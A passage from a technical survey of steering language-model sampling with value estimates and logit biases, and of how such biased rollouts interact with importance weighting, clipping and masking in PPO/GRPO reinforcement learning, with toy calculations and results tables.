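Rohatgi and colleagues show that even accurate value estimates can fail on long texts. In their example, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the goal is to avoid c. The letters a and b are equally good, but the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. With ε = 0.1, the sampler chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 10 letters, the total variation distance from the right distribution is only about 0.06, but after 1,000 letters it is about 0.55. For small errors, the distance grows with the square root of the length.

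The error builds up because the sampler normalises at every step. Each estimate is at most 10% too high, however long the text, but the sampler repeatedly makes slightly wrong choices and does not go back to correct them. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error does not build up if the estimates are consistent with each other, meaning that the value of a text equals the average value of its next steps under the base model. Values learned by a neural network need not have this property.

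They give another example in which the estimates lag by one token. In the task with random binary digits, suppose the estimated value ignores the latest digit. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but 0 and 1 always get the same bias, so the guided model writes exactly what the base model would. The estimates contain useful information, but it comes one step too late to affect the choice.

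Their remedy, a sampler called VGB, can use late information because it can delete tokens it has already added. At each step it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimated values. It is likely to delete a beginning that looked good but turned out badly. If the scores of finished texts are right, the finished texts follow p* exactly in the long run, even if the values of partial texts are wrong. In tests on bracket strings and short Python test cases, VGB came closer to the target distribution than simpler samplers.

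These difficulties are a reason to train on whole texts instead. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training objectives with the same optimum. The token-level objective needs the soft value at every point in a text, while the response-level objective needs only the final reward and one number per prompt.

### Looking ahead by sampling

A sampler can also estimate soft values without training, by generating continuations and averaging their scores. *Scalable Power Sampling* does this for the power distribution, the whole-text counterpart of a low temperature. The power distribution is a p* whose reward is the text's own log-probability, so it needs no external reward.

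In the paper's example, a model answering "2 + 2" starts with a plan 40% of the time and a guess 60% of the time. It reaches the right answer in 95% of cases after a plan and 55% after a guess. A temperature of 0.25 reduces the probability of planning from 40% to 16.5%, while the corresponding power distribution raises it from 40% to about 55%, because guessing splits its probability almost evenly between two answers.

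In the experiments, the sampler considers 8 candidates at a time and generates 8 continuations of each. The estimated values are right on average, but computing probabilities from them involves dividing one estimate by another, which introduces a bias. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, removes most of this bias. Leaving out the correction lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3%.

Low-temperature sampling is the same method without the look-ahead, so comparing the two roughly measures what the soft value adds. The table gives accuracy first without look-ahead, then with it. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

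| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% → 70.8% | 52.4% → 75.6% | 30.3% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0% → 75.8% | 51.2% → 60.4% | 35.3% → 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.6% → 46.4% | 42.7% → 48.7% | 43.0% → 36.4% |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but not in the ninth. Sampling more faithfully from the power distribution does not necessarily give better answers, because a text's probability is only a proxy for its correctness.

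Generating continuations for every candidate takes a lot of computation. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by estimating future value only at certain points. The method generates many texts in parallel, as sequential Monte Carlo does, and multiplies each text's weight by its estimated future value when it resamples. Resampling can then drop an opening with poor prospects before it reaches a dead end. The estimate comes from short continuations or from a small network that reads the model's internal state. Nguyen and colleagues report higher accuracy in less time than other methods that need no training.

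### Experiments with the future correction

Tan and colleagues, who call the missing look-ahead factor the future correction, apply the idea to a reward that a model computes from its own probabilities. The model scores each answer after two different prompts, one announcing a response "with excellent reasoning" and one announcing a response "with wrong reasoning". The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Used one token at a time, it gives the bias

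(log p(k | good prompt, s) − log p(k | bad prompt, s)) / α.

This has the same form as the DExperts bias, with one model in both roles, except that here a smaller α means stronger steering. Sampling from p* would also require the future correction, which is as hard to compute as Z*.

Tan and colleagues therefore approximate p* with a form of beam search. The method extends 16 texts in parallel by up to 32 tokens each. It then scores each text by its average log-probability per token plus its average bias, keeps the best four, and makes four copies of each. Extending the texts this far before choosing among them allows the effects of a bad start to appear in the score.

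The table shows accuracy on MATH500. Ordinary beam search ranks texts by log-probability alone. Power sampling is the method from *Scalable Power Sampling*. Tan and colleagues ran power sampling and the contrastive method at two settings each, and the table gives the better result for each method.

| Model | Low temperature | Beam search | Power sampling | Contrastive beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
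| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63.2% | 65.6% | 64.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 46.2% |

The contrastive method was best or tied for best in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary beam search, which took about twice as long as plain sampling. When Tan and colleagues gave ordinary beam search 24 texts instead of 16, the contrastive method's lead on MATH500 shrank to between 1 and 4 points for three of the models. For the smallest model, the lead grew slightly, from 8 to 9 points. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a lead of one or two points could be due to chance.

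Choosing the better setting after seeing the results also overstates the method's performance, because a user would not know in advance which to choose. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.3% with weak steering but only 23.5% with strong steering, slightly below the 24.7% it scored with ordinary beam search.

The wording of the prompts matters. In a separate test, the smallest model scored 50.9% on MATH500 with the contrasting prompts, 39.8% without them, and 38.0% with two neutral prompts that only assigned the response to one control group or another. Timing also matters, since using the same reward only to choose among 16 finished answers brought little improvement.

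But the method sets the future correction to 1 beyond each 32-token block, as a plain token-by-token bias would, so these gains do not measure the effect of computing it. Tan and colleagues did not test the plain bias, so their results cannot separate the benefit of looking 32 tokens ahead from the benefit of the contrasting prompts.

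## When do biased samples make reinforcement learning off-policy?

Unlike the methods for finding a good bias, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A bias can help it by making rare behaviour common in the rollouts. If a model begins a step with "Wait" only 1% of the time, a batch of rollouts contains few examples of what follows. Raising that rate to 50% with a bias provides many more. But these rollouts come from the biased model q, while the weights define the base model p. Whether this makes training off-policy depends on which of the two models the training program uses in its formula.

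### Why the policy gradient needs the model's own rollouts

Training tries to raise the average reward, Σ p(y) × r(y). It follows the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises this sum fastest. The reward of a finished text does not depend on the weights, so only p(y) changes:

gradient = Σ r(y) × ∇p(y),

where ∇ stands for "the gradient of". No program can go through every possible text. But ∇p(y) equals p(y) × ∇log p(y), which gives

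gradient = Σ p(y) × r(y) × ∇log p(y).

This is an average over texts from p, so a program can estimate it by sampling rollouts, computing r(y) × ∇log p(y) for each, and taking the mean. This method is called REINFORCE, and the tutorial *Off-Policy RL* (2025) derives it this way.

The program never multiplies by the p(y) at the front of the sum, because sampling from p already accounts for it. A text that is twice as likely turns up twice as often. If the rollouts come from q, texts turn up in proportion to q(y), so the same calculation estimates an average weighted by q(y) instead of p(y).

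Most methods also subtract a baseline c from the reward, and the difference is called the rollout's advantage. A constant baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, because the average of ∇log p(y) over texts from p is zero. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several rollouts per prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

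### Three ways to treat the bias

A program that trains on biased rollouts has three options.

- **Keep the bias in the loss.** The loss is the formula that the program differentiates. The program adds the same biases to the logits there as the sampler did, so it computes ∇log q(y). The trained policy is then the biased model, and training is on-policy.
- **Correct for the bias.** The program computes ∇log p(y) without the bias and multiplies each rollout's contribution by the importance weight p(y) / q(y). Training is off-policy, and the weights make up for it.
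- **Ignore the bias.** The program computes ∇log p(y) without the bias and uses no weights. Training is off-policy, and nothing makes up for it.

When correcting for biased samples, the program has to treat the importance weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, even though the weight depends on the model. Differentiating the weight along with log p(y) adds a term that is not part of the policy gradient and biases the estimate, as Li (2025) shows in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library.

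### The average update to one logit

The three options are easiest to compare for a model that takes a single action, such as choosing one token, and whose only parameters are its logits. Action k earns the reward r(k). The component of ∇log p(a) for the logit of k is 1 − p(k) if the sampled action a is k, and −p(k) otherwise. A well-rewarded rollout therefore raises the logit of its own action and lowers the other logits.

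Write m(p) for the average reward under p and m(q) for the average under q. With rollouts from p, the average update to the logit of k is

p(k) × (r(k) − c) − p(k) × (m(p) − c) = p(k) × (r(k) − m(p)).

The baseline cancels. If the program keeps the bias in the loss, q replaces p everywhere, and the result is q(k) × (r(k) − m(q)). If it corrects for the bias, the weights turn the average over q back into an average over p, so the first result returns. If it ignores the bias, the rollouts come from q but the −p(k) comes from the base model:

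q(k) × (r(k) − c) − p(k) × (m(q) − c).

With the mean reward of the rollouts as the baseline, c equals m(q) and the second term disappears.

| Treatment | Model in the loss | Weight | Average update to the logit of k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the bias | q | none | q(k) × (r(k) − m(q)) |
| Correct for the bias | p | p / q | p(k) × (r(k) − m(p)) |
| Ignore the bias | p | none | q(k) × (r(k) − m(q)) |

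In this simple case, ignoring the bias has the same average effect as keeping it, and correcting for it has the same average effect as never applying it.

### An action raised from 1% to 50%

Suppose action k has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and the only other action has a reward of 0. A bias of 4.6 multiplies the odds of k by 99, which raises its probability to 50%. If the program keeps or ignores the bias, the average update to k's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, times the learning rate. If it corrects for the bias, the update is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, times the learning rate, the same as without a bias.

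After correction, the push is the same size on average as with unbiased rollouts, because k appears in 50 times as many rollouts but each of those has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is more precise for the same number of rollouts. With the base model's mean reward as the baseline, estimating the push to within a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,700 unbiased rollouts but only 96 biased and weighted ones.

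A program that keeps the bias in the loss optimizes the biased model's reward instead of the unbiased model's. Its average update starts at 0.25 because the biased model already takes action k half the time. Once training has raised k's probability to 99% with the bias on, the odds of k are 99 to 1. Switching the bias off divides those odds by 99, which leaves k at 50%. By then the average update has shrunk to 0.0099, although the model without the bias still chooses wrongly half the time and its gradient would be 0.25.

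The table shows about how many average updates, at a learning rate of 0.1, raise k's probability without the bias from 1% to a given value.

| Probability of k without the bias | Fixed bias, kept or ignored | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80 | 480 |
| 50% | 540 | 540 |
| 90% | 4,500 | 610 |

A fixed bias speeds up the early stage sixfold, saves nothing by the time k reaches 50%, and then slows training down. Recomputing the bias as the model changes fixes this. If the bias always brings k's probability to 50%, the target that Yang and colleagues use, the push stays at 0.25. After about 90 updates, the model gives k a probability of 50% on its own, and the bias has fallen to zero. The program must record each bias and treat it as a constant. If it also differentiated the formula for the bias, k's probability in the loss would be 50% whatever its logit was, so the logit would receive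 no update.

Leaving a large bias on for too long also makes a corrected update noisy. If action k has a probability of 50% without the bias and 99% with it, the other action appears in only 1% of rollouts, each with a weight of 50, so half of the average update comes from that 1%.

### When ignoring the bias differs from keeping it

The two treatments match only with the right baseline. For any other baseline c, ignoring the bias adds

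(q(k) − p(k)) × (m(q) − c)

to the average update. If the baseline is below the mean reward, this term pulls the model towards the sampling policy. If it is above, the term pushes the model away. Suppose both actions earn 1 and there is no baseline. Neither action is better, and keeping the bias in the loss gives an average update of zero. Ignoring it raises k's logit by 0.49, only because the sampler chose k more often than the base model would have. *Off-Policy RL* describes this effect as cloning the policy that generated the data.

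Mixing biased and unbiased rollouts in a group does not cause this problem in a one-step task if the baseline is the mean of the whole group. Guided-RLVR uses the bias in eight of the ten rollouts per prompt. With that mix, action k would make up about 40% of the rollouts instead of 50%, and ignoring the bias would give a push of 0.24 instead of 0.25.

In longer texts, ignoring the bias changes the average update even when the baseline is the group's mean reward, because the expected reward changes over the course of the text. After a given opening, the extra term depends on the difference between the biased model's average reward from that point and the baseline. Suppose "Wait" has no effect on the answer, and a bias raises its probability from 1% to 50%. The group's mean reward is 0.5, but the model succeeds 80% of the time after a good opening and 20% after a bad one. If the loss ignores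 the bias, the average update raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.15 after the good opening and lowers it by the same amount after the bad one. The model learns to write "Wait" after good openings, even though the word doesn't help. If the loss includes the bias, both average updates are zero.

### What the PPO and GRPO ratio corrects

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method on which GRPO builds, uses each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update the model has changed, so the rollouts are slightly out of date. Both methods therefore multiply each token's advantage by a ratio,

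probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy,

where the old policy is the model as it was when the batch began. This is an importance weight, and it is the right one if the old policy produced the rollouts.

The probability ratio in standard PPO and GRPO does not correct for a logit bias that the program leaves out of both probabilities. At the first update, the new and old policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 for every token, however strong the bias was. In the example, the correct weights are 0.02 for action k and 1.98 for the other action. At later updates, the ratio reflects only how much the model has changed since the batch began.

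The more general mistake, which Li lists as a common one in implementations, is to assume that the old policy generated the rollouts. The policy that generated them is often different, even without a logit bias. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that training systems usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give noticeably different probabilities, and for a few tokens one gives a probability of 1 and the other 0.

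The full weight has two factors, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write out for each token:

new / sampling = (old / sampling) × (new / old).

The ratio in PPO and GRPO is only the second factor. The first factor corrects for a logit bias, along with any numerical differences between the two programs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the same product for a sampler that deliberately departs from the model's own probabilities, and caps the first factor. If the training program also applies the bias when it computes the loss, both the new and the old probability include it, and the second factor is enough.

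To compute the first factor, the training program needs the probability that the sampler used for each token. vLLM's default log-probabilities leave out the bias. If the program uses them, the first factor is close to 1 for every token, and the bias goes uncorrected even though the program appears to correct for it. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to obtain the adjusted log-probabilities.

PPO also clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio rises above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio falls below 0.8. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that this limit on the size of updates matters far more in GRPO than importance sampling does.

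Clipping also takes effect sooner if the program ignores the bias. With the bias kept, the ratio for k reaches the limit of 1.2 when k goes from 50% to 60%, which takes a rise of 0.41 in its logit. With the bias ignored, k only has to go from 1% to 1.2%, which takes a rise of 0.18. After that, the rollouts with k drop out of the remaining updates on that batch, and the push on k falls from 0.25 to about 0.003.

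A program that corrects for the bias should clip only the second factor. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that clipping the full weight can block an update before the model has changed at all. Suppose action k earns 0 and the other action earns 1. Rollouts with k have a negative advantage and a weight of 0.02, already below the clipping limit of 0.8, while rollouts with the other action have a positive advantage and a weight of 1.98, already above the limit of 1.2. Clipping the full weight removes both kinds of rollout from the update, so the model never learns to avoid k.

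Liang and colleagues also note that GRPO computes its baseline from the sampling policy's rollouts. With exact weights, this does not change the average direction of the update, since any constant baseline cancels. But many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.5 with the bias and 0.1 without it. With large groups, the corrected push on k is therefore 0.02, instead of the 0.1 that training without a bias would give.

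### Whole-text weights and per-token weights

For a text of many tokens, the exact weight is the product of the tokens' ratios. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) shows that this weight gives the right average even when different versions of the model wrote different parts of a text, as long as the denominator of each ratio is the probability the token had when it was sampled. The same applies to a bias that is active only at some steps or differs between rollouts.

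The drawback is variance, for which Tong and colleagues cite a bound inversely proportional to the effective sample size. In the earlier example with a bias of +0.5 on a common token, 1,000 long texts had an effective sample size of only about 2.4, so an update from such a batch would depend on a handful of rollouts.

Li describes a related problem, the "length trap". If each token's ratio is about 1.1, a text of 10 tokens has a weight of 2.6 and one of 100 tokens nearly 14,000, so a fixed upper limit rejects the long text. However, the typical long text has a very small weight and a few have enormous ones, because over rollouts from the sampling policy the ratios average 1 and their logarithms average less than zero. With the +0.5 bias, a typical text of 50 tokens has a weight of about 0.67, and a typical text of 500 tokens about 0.02. A limit that removes the few enormous weights therefore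 gives long texts too little influence overall.

Most training programs instead give each token its own ratio, which Zheng and colleagues justify as an approximation. If every ratio is 1 plus a small number, the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of those small numbers, and the gradient of that sum uses one ratio per token. The approximation holds only when the two policies are close, and a ratio of 0.02 is far from 1. According to Li, the error can grow with the square of the text's length.

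A per-token weight corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not how often that text occurs or what the biased model writes afterwards. The toy model that writes A or B and then X or Y shows the second error. The bias multiplies the odds of X by 4, which raises X from 50% to 80% after A. Suppose only AX earns a reward of 1, and the baseline is the mean reward of the rollouts, 0.4.

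| Treatment | Average update to A at the first step | Average update to X after A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bias in sampling | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Whole-text weights | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Per-token weights | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Bias kept in the loss | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Bias ignored | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Per-token weights give the right update for X but too large an update for A. A has no bias, so its weight is 1, but the biased model succeeds after A 80% of the time, while the base model does so only 50% of the time.

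The first error appears when the biased token comes early. If a bias raises "Wait" from 1% to 50%, per-token weights keep the update on "Wait" itself small, but the tokens after it get updates as if the base model wrote "Wait" half the time, which is fifty times too often. This is an error only if the goal is the base model's own average reward, and someone who wants the model to get better at continuing after "Wait" may welcome it.

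### Caps and filters

A cap replaces any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that large training systems such as LlamaRL and AReaL use capped weights. It also describes a related method that discards tokens or whole texts with extreme weights. Li gives typical limits of 1.5 to 5 for single tokens and 2 to 10 for whole texts.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula that also shows which biased tokens a cap affects. If p is a token's probability in the training program, and ε is its log-odds there minus its log-odds in the sampler, then its weight is

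p + (1 − p) × exp(ε).

If a token has a logit bias b and there is no other bias or numerical difference, ε is −b. A token that the bias promotes therefore has a weight below 1, which a cap doesn't change, but a suppressed token can have a very large weight. For example, a bias of −3 lowers the probability of "wait" from 20% to 1.2%, and each "wait" that is still sampled has a weight of about 16. A cap of 2 reduces that weight to about an eighth of its correct value.

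Yu and colleagues measured the accidental mismatch between two programs running a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The squared weights averaged about 23, compared with 1 when there is no weighting, because a few tokens had extreme values. They cap ε instead of the weight because, they argue, an accidental difference of a given size in log-odds is about equally abnormal for likely and unlikely tokens. This argument does not apply to a deliberate bias, whose ε is known and intended. A cap may still be worthwhile there, but only to reduce the variance.

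Capping also makes the baseline matter again, which *Off-Policy RL* points out for clipped weights in general. Suppose the bias raises the probability of k from 1% to 90%, and k again earns 1 and the other action 0. Rollouts with the other action have a weight of 9.9, which a cap reduces to 2. The push on k stays almost exactly correct, at 0.0098, if the baseline is the base model's mean reward of 0.01, but falls to 0.0028 if the baseline is the rollouts' mean reward of 0.9.

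Filters with a lower limit are riskier, because they remove the samples the bias was meant to supply. One of Li's example settings keeps only tokens with ratios between 0.5 and 2. If the bias raised the probability of k from 1% to 50%, this filter would discard every k, which has a ratio of 0.02, and keep every other action, which has a ratio of 1.98. Another filter uses the geometric mean of a text's ratios, which avoids the length trap, and typically requires it to be between 0.999 and 1.001. If the bias raised "Wait" from 1% to 50% at only one point in a 500-token text, the mean would be 0.992 if the model wrote "Wait" there and 1.0014 if it did not, so the filter would discard the text in either case.

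*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its open model, describes a filter that drops a rollout if its advantage is negative and its tokens were, on average, much more likely under the sampling policy than under the current model. Tokens promoted by a logit bias increase this average difference. If the bias is strong enough, the filter could drop failures that contain the promoted word but keep successes that contain it, which would make the word look more useful than it is.

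### Bans and cut-offs

Importance weights cannot correct for an action that the sampler never takes. Suppose action k has a probability of 1% and is the only action that has a reward. If k is banned, every rollout gets a reward of 0, and the average update is zero instead of 0.0099.

Leaving a ban out of the loss causes a different problem, because it can shift the logits on average even when every valid action earns the same reward. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies programs that play strategy games, where many actions are against the rules at any given moment. In its example, four actions have equal logits, one of them is invalid, every valid action earns a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The sampler masks the invalid action and picks the first one. If the loss includes the mask, the update is +0.67 for the first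 action's logit, −0.33 for each of the other two valid actions, and 0 for the invalid one. If the loss omits the mask, the update is +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others, including the invalid one. Averaged over all three valid choices, omitting the mask lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25 and raises each valid one by 0.08. With the mask in the loss, the average update is zero.

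Huang and Ontañón prove that using the same mask in sampling and in the loss gives a valid policy gradient for the masked model. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a fixed, very low number, and both operations are differentiable. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls masking only during sampling "naive", because the policy that acts is not the policy that the update assumes, and reports that it performed worse on larger tasks.

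Top-k and top-p cut-offs act as bans, so they create the same mismatch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that applying a cut-off in sampling but not in the loss violates the conditions for importance sampling and destabilises training. DeepSeek's sampler therefore saves the set of allowed tokens at each step, and the training program applies the same sets to the current model. The sets must be saved because the model changes with every update, and a cut-off recomputed from the new probabilities might exclude a token that the rollout contains. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same solution, but its own experiments use the simpler method of turning off both cut-offs and sampling at a temperature of 1.

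Using the same mask in sampling and in the loss keeps the bias in the loss, so it trains the masked model and doesn't establish how the model will behave without the mask. Suppose a good and a bad action each have a probability of 40%, and a banned one has 20%. With the mask applied, training raises the good action's probability from 50% to 99% and leaves the banned action's logit unchanged. If the mask is then removed, the banned action has a probability of 4.7%. This depends only on where its logit started and how far the others moved, since no rollout tested the action. In a language model, the logits share weights, so training could also raise or lower that probability by changing the banned action's logit.

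## What do training experiments show about correcting for the bias?

If the training loss leaves out a logit bias used in sampling, the model may learn to write the promoted word whether or not it helps. Yang and colleagues' method, Guided-RLVR, leaves the bias out, and accuracy still rises. They did not run a version that corrects for the bias, so their result doesn't show whether a correction would help. Experiments with grammar masks, sampling temperatures, low-precision rollouts and old rollouts provide further evidence, because these also make the sampling policy differ from the trained policy.

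### Boosted connectives

The controller is a small network that selects which of nine connectives to boost to 50% probability. It acts only at sentence ends where the next token's entropy is clearly higher than at any of the previous three sentence ends.

Each group of ten rollouts contains eight guided rollouts, one ordinary sample, and one unguided rollout produced by greedy decoding. The loss treats all ten as ordinary samples from the unbiased model, and Yang and colleagues state that the probability ratio in the loss does not correct for guided sampling.

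On mathematics problems, a rollout also earns a small bonus if it is correct and contains a connective that the controller promoted. The bonus is larger if the reasoning made the answer more predictable to the model.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO and tested on 500 MATH problems. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that are correct, and pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of 16.

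| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Guided-RLVR | 65.6% | 80.6% |
| Random connective | 63.4% | 77.2% |
| Always "Wait" | 63.9% | 78.2% |
| No entropy threshold | 62.1% | 79.2% |
| No bonus | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Bonus for all rollouts | 64.6% | 79.4% |
| Controller not trained in advance | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Boosted positions left out of the loss | 63.8% | 80.0% |

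The gain in pass@16 is six problems. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the same model's pass@1 on MATH rose only from 65.2% to 65.5%.

Yang and colleagues also averaged ten scores from five benchmarks. The middle column below shows results for the better of two rival methods, both of which encourage exploration through the training signal without changing the sampler.

| Model and method | Plain | Best rival | Guided-RLVR |
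| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | 56.0 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 60.6 | 69.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 63.2 | 70.4 | 71.7 |

Guided-RLVR had the best average score in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. On Qwen3-4B, it improved greatly over plain training, but a competing method without a logit bias achieved most of the same gain, so little of that gain can be attributed to the logit bias in particular.

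### How much of the gain comes from the bias?

Without the bonus, Guided-RLVR did no better on MATH than plain GRPO. The bonus is at most 0.002, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all ten answers to a problem are correct, five earn the full bonus and five earn none. The standard deviation is then 0.001, and the advantages are about +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. A small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation reduces the effect somewhat. The bonus may therefore matter most on problems the model already solves, where correctness alone gives no signal.

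Yang and colleagues did not use the bonus on the programming benchmark, so it provides a separate test of the bias. Guided-RLVR beat plain training in all eight comparisons there, by 0.2 to 1.4 points and by 0.8 on average. The bias may therefore bring a small gain of its own, although each difference is only one to seven of the 500 test problems.

The choice of word and position also matters. Random connectives and a constant "Wait" both raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16 below plain GRPO, meaning the model solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts. Without the entropy threshold, the whole gain disappeared, and the model's entropy rose during training to well above its starting level. It stayed lower with the threshold. Removing the threshold makes boosts more frequent, which widens the gap between the sampling policy and the trained policy and also interrupts sentences where the model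 already had a good continuation. Either effect could explain the lost gain, and the experiment can't separate them.

The model's answers varied more with Guided-RLVR, which ignores the bias, than with plain GRPO. Over 128 samples per problem, a measure of how much the wording differed between answers was 0.70 with Guided-RLVR and 0.60 with GRPO. The share of equations that appeared in only one answer was also higher, at 0.16 against 0.13. Answers were about as long as before on MATH and shorter on the three competition benchmarks.

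### Why these variants don't test a correction

The variant closest to a correction excludes from the loss every position where the controller boosted a word, even if the sampler then drew a different word. The next table compares this variant with real importance weights for a connective whose probability the sampler raises from 1% to 50%.

| Treatment | Connective | Other token at that position | Later tokens |
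| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided-RLVR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position left out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-token weights | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Whole-text weights | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.02 or 1.98 |

Leaving the position out has almost the same effect on the connective as a per-token weight, but it also discards the alternatives, whose weight should nearly double. It also changes how GRPO averages over the remaining tokens. Pass@1 fell by 1.8 points and pass@16 by 0.6. These drops may mean that learning to write the connectives is useful in itself, or that the signal from the alternatives is also necessary.

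Whole-text weights would probably cancel most of the exploration. A rollout with three successful boosts of this size would have a weight of 0.02³, or 0.000008, so it would barely affect the update. Per-token weights would avoid this, so a test would need to apply them to the same guided rollouts, and ideally add a third run with the boost included in the loss.

It would also help to know how often the trained model writes these connectives when the controller is off. If the loss teaches the boosted words regardless of merit, the model should use them more often after training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish this.

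### A mask that stays on

*GrammarRL* describes training for a model that will always run under a grammar mask. For each input, it trains on three masked samples and the best text from a masked beam search. The loss uses the model's unmasked probabilities without importance weights, so it does not account for the mask. The beam search text could not have an importance weight anyway, because beam search is deterministic and provides no sampling probability.

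The paper leaves out the mask because renormalising can make an implausible text look likely. In one example, the model translates an English sentence into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. It starts with "THE", which has a probability of 82%. The grammar has no gloss "THE", so the mask forces the model to finish "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it assigns almost no probability. The mask raises the probability of those forced tokens to 1, which hides the mistake that their low original probabilities would reveal.

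This is a good reason to score texts without the mask, as *GrammarRL* does when it computes rewards. The case for leaving the mask out of the loss is weaker. Where the mask allows only one token, a loss that includes the mask gives no update for that token. A loss without the mask raises or lowers that token's probability along with the rest of the text, even though the mask will force the token at test time. These extra updates could help by making the required format more probable under the model, or they could waste part of the training. *GrammarRL* reports no run with the mask in the loss, although including it worked better in the strategy-game experiments.

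The reward needs no labelled answers. It combines the probability the untrained model assigns to the output given the input with how well that model can reconstruct the input from the output. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into glosses, and F1 scores for classifying scientific abstracts and extracting names. F1 penalises both wrong and missing answers. All outputs obey the grammar.

| Task and model size | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | Trained, greedy |
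| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glosses, 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Glosses, 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Names, 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Names, 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

Training improved greedy decoding in every case, by 9.8 points on average across these models and a 3B one. Training with an uncorrected mask can therefore be useful, at least when the mask also applies at test time. The gains depend heavily on the reward. When the 8B model was trained with only the reconstruction half of the reward, its score for names fell to 0.597, well below its untrained score.

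A more extreme sampler did hurt performance on one task. When the beam search that supplied the fourth text kept ten candidates instead of three, the 1B model's gloss score dropped from 0.570 to 0.470. The other two scores barely changed. *GrammarRL* attributes the drop to a shift in the distribution of candidate texts, but doesn't test whether a correction would prevent it.

The paper also reports attempts to correct for the mask without training. One method generated ten masked texts and chose the one from which the model could best reconstruct the input. A second method used the same reconstruction signal and added importance weights for the mask. The correction had no consistent benefit in this setting. The second method scored 4.4 points lower than the first on glosses, but 1.2 higher on abstracts and 2.3 higher on names.

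These results are relevant to a permanent ban or output format, but less so to a bias that developers use only to collect rollouts and then remove, because nobody tested the trained models without the mask.

### Rollouts at another temperature

Temperature resembles a logit bias that changes at every step. If the sampler applies a temperature and the loss does not, training is off-policy.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in models trained to reason more briefly. The method samples eight answers per question and trains the model to imitate the correct ones that fit within 3,500 tokens. At a temperature of 1, it cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 and kept accuracy at about 60%. At 0.3 and 0.6, answers became too short and accuracy fell, sometimes collapsing. At 1.2 and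 1.5, the training loss kept rising.

Zhao and colleagues blame the broken on-policy assumption, and the design of their loss makes this plausible. The loss has no baseline and uses only successful answers, so every rollout it uses pulls the model towards the sampling policy. At a low temperature, the model imitates a sharper version of its own distribution, which makes the next round of samples sharper still, while a high temperature flattens the distribution further each round. The table shows this for a choice between two tokens, assuming that the model copies the sampler's probabilities exactly in each round, though real updates are much smaller.

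| | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.5 | Fixed bias of +1 |
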